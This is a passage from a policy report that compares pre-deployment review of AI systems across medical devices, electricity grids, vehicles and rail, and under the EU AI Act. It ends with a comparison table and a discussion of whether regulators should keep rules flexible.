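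The FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could work for common errors that staff notice within days, but it would work less well for missed diagnoses, which may take months to discover. The FDA's paper imposes no requirements, and Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come.

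FDA authorisation also applies to the maker's product and doesn't require each hospital to test it on its own patients. Software that only decides what an insurer will pay for, such as the tools in the Medicare trial, is generally not a medical device, but other rules apply to it. Since 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds.

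### Electricity grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the large American power networks, and a federal regulator approves them. Regional bodies audit power companies' compliance, and the maximum penalty is more than $1 million a day for each violation.

One of these standards requires the kind of prior assessment that most AI systems do not have to undergo. It covers remedial action schemes, which are automatic equipment that detects predetermined problems on the grid and responds, for instance by disconnecting a power station. The owner of a new scheme must send the design to the regional reliability coordinator, which has four months to review it. The owner must then fix any reliability problems the coordinator finds and get its approval before putting the scheme into service. Planners must re-examine each scheme at least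 every five years, including how it interacts with other automatic equipment.

These schemes mostly follow fixed rules. A learned model that schedules batteries to make money would probably not count as one, because it does not respond to a predetermined grid problem. Planners study a large battery's effect on the grid before it connects, but new scheduling software triggers another study only if the local planner treats it as a significant change. The company in the earlier example could therefore give its 12 batteries a new agent that can reverse them all at once, without anyone outside the company examining the agent.

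NERC has no standard specifically for machine learning in real-time operations. Its white paper on the subject is guidance, and treats the software as an aid to operators, who remain responsible for the grid. Some general standards still require operators in the main control rooms to hold a NERC certificate, and the most important control centres to test changes to their computer systems before using them. Those tests concern cyber security, so a model that forecasts demand badly could still pass them.

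In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from several countries, led by those of the US and Australia, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, use it only where the case for it is strong, test it before deployment, and keep people able to override it. They also warn that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. The principles are consistent with the six-agency advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, and both are voluntary.

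### Cars and trains

Before selling a car in the United States, the manufacturer must itself certify that the car meets federal safety standards for things such as brakes, lights and airbags. The federal regulator buys and tests some models after they go on sale, investigates defects, and can order a recall or seek fines, but it does not approve cars beforehand. The standards include no general test of whether software can drive, so a robotaxi with ordinary controls can comply with all of them before anyone in government has seen evidence of how well it drives.

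States decide who may operate self-driving cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Another agency must approve paid rides. To test without a driver, a company must specify where and under what conditions the car will operate, certify that it has tested the car under matching conditions, have $5 million of insurance or its equivalent, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the car.

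The department relies largely on the company's own evidence, but it can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit, and it has suspended Cruise's permits. Other states ask for much less. Texas required no state permit for driverless cars until it passed a law in 2025.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require companies to get government authorisation before their cars can legally drive themselves. The safety principles used to decide authorisation must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The authorised company remains responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences that occur while the system is in control. This addresses the "moral crumple zone" more directly than American law does.

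Under the Act, the government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and a company that gives false safety information commits a crime. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services starting earlier.

Railways have had stricter rules for much longer. A British metro or tram operator that introduces new trains or equipment with significant new risks must have an independent, competent person verify that they are safe. This duty applies whether or not the equipment contains AI.

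### The EU AI Act

Of these laws, only the EU AI Act covers parts of all four sectors. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and acting as a safety component in electricity supply or road traffic.

The provider, usually the developer, must set up risk management, check its data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must confirm that it meets these requirements. For the uses listed above, the provider can generally do this without an outside assessor.

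Before first using a high-risk system, lenders and life and health insurers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the result. Operators of critical infrastructure are exempt from this duty. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a lender with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

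These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Vehicles mostly stay under their own approval laws. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A lender could deploy a credit model in November 2027 and avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, which may discourage it from replacing an outdated model.

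The list also leaves out some of the most fully delegated decisions. The credit category explicitly excludes fraud detection, so a block like the one Halifax imposed would not be high-risk. Trading agents are not on the list. Software that schedules batteries for profit is probably not a "safety component", although a bad schedule could cause a blackout.

### Gaps and the case for flexibility

| System | Assessment before deployment | Who checks | If the organisation does not do it | Status |
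|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model at a large US bank | Bank validates it, generally before first use | Examiners | No criticism for that alone; action if the practice is unsafe or illegal | Guidance |
| AI agent at a US bank | Bank chooses its own controls | Examiners | Same | Guidance |
| Trading algorithm in the EU | Firm tests it before use or a substantial update | National regulators | Fines or limits on trading | Law |
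| Medical device in the US | Maker submits evidence before sale, for most moderate and high risks | FDA | Sale is illegal | Law |
| Exempt decision-support software in the US | None by the FDA | Clinician, in use | – | Exempt by law |
| Remedial action scheme on the US grid | Owner submits the design before use | Reliability coordinator | Fines | Law |
| Learned battery scheduler in the US | No specific duty | Nobody routinely | – | Voluntary principles |
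| Robotaxi, US federal rules | Maker certifies the vehicle before sale | Federal regulator, afterwards | Recall or fines | Law |
| Robotaxi in California | Company tests it before each permit | Two state agencies | No permit, or suspension | Law |
| Self-driving car in Britain | Company shows that it meets the test before authorisation | Government | No authorisation | Law, not yet fully in force |
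| Credit, life or health insurance AI in the EU | Provider before sale; lender or insurer before first use | National authorities, mostly afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Law, from December 2027 |

Whether a system gets an independent check before deployment depends more on its legal category than on the harm it could do. A device that reads heart signals needs FDA review, but whether a sepsis alert does depends on how the FDA interprets four criteria. The OCC's tiers rank systems by their consequences, which is a better basis for deciding which systems to check, but the tiers are not binding on banks.

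Hardly any of these rules address the risk of several organisations' systems failing together. Under SR 26-2, a bank should consider whether its own models share data or assumptions with each other, but this does not extend to other banks' models. The main exception is the grid's review of remedial action schemes. Market-wide safeguards such as those Sarah Breeden proposed would be another exception if regulators adopted them.

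Regulators have reasons not to write detailed rules for language-model agents. A rule written in 2024 would already be out of date, and a bank that has to wait for a new rule may keep using a worse system. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, expects banks' other risk controls to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can tell unsafe adoption from a properly controlled experiment, and that it does not want to deter banks from trying useful tools.

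Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools they can use to regulate AI. In medicine, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's two measures of risk in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful products.

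Critics reply that flexibility leaves the hardest judgements to the organisations that benefit from deployment. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint about agentic AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance may be impractical but argues that banks must still manage the risks.

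Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her objection concerns cyber risks, but it also weakens Harker's case, because examiners need to be able to act on what they find if they are to replace detailed rules.

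Rapid change is a better reason to avoid prescribing one test for every agent than to impose no duty to test at all. A regulator could require a company to state what its system may do, show how it tested those limits, and have someone independent review the evidence, without prescribing the test method. The review of grid protection schemes works roughly this way. Its four-month timetable would be far too slow for software that changes every few weeks, but a regulator could approve planned changes in advance, as the FDA does.
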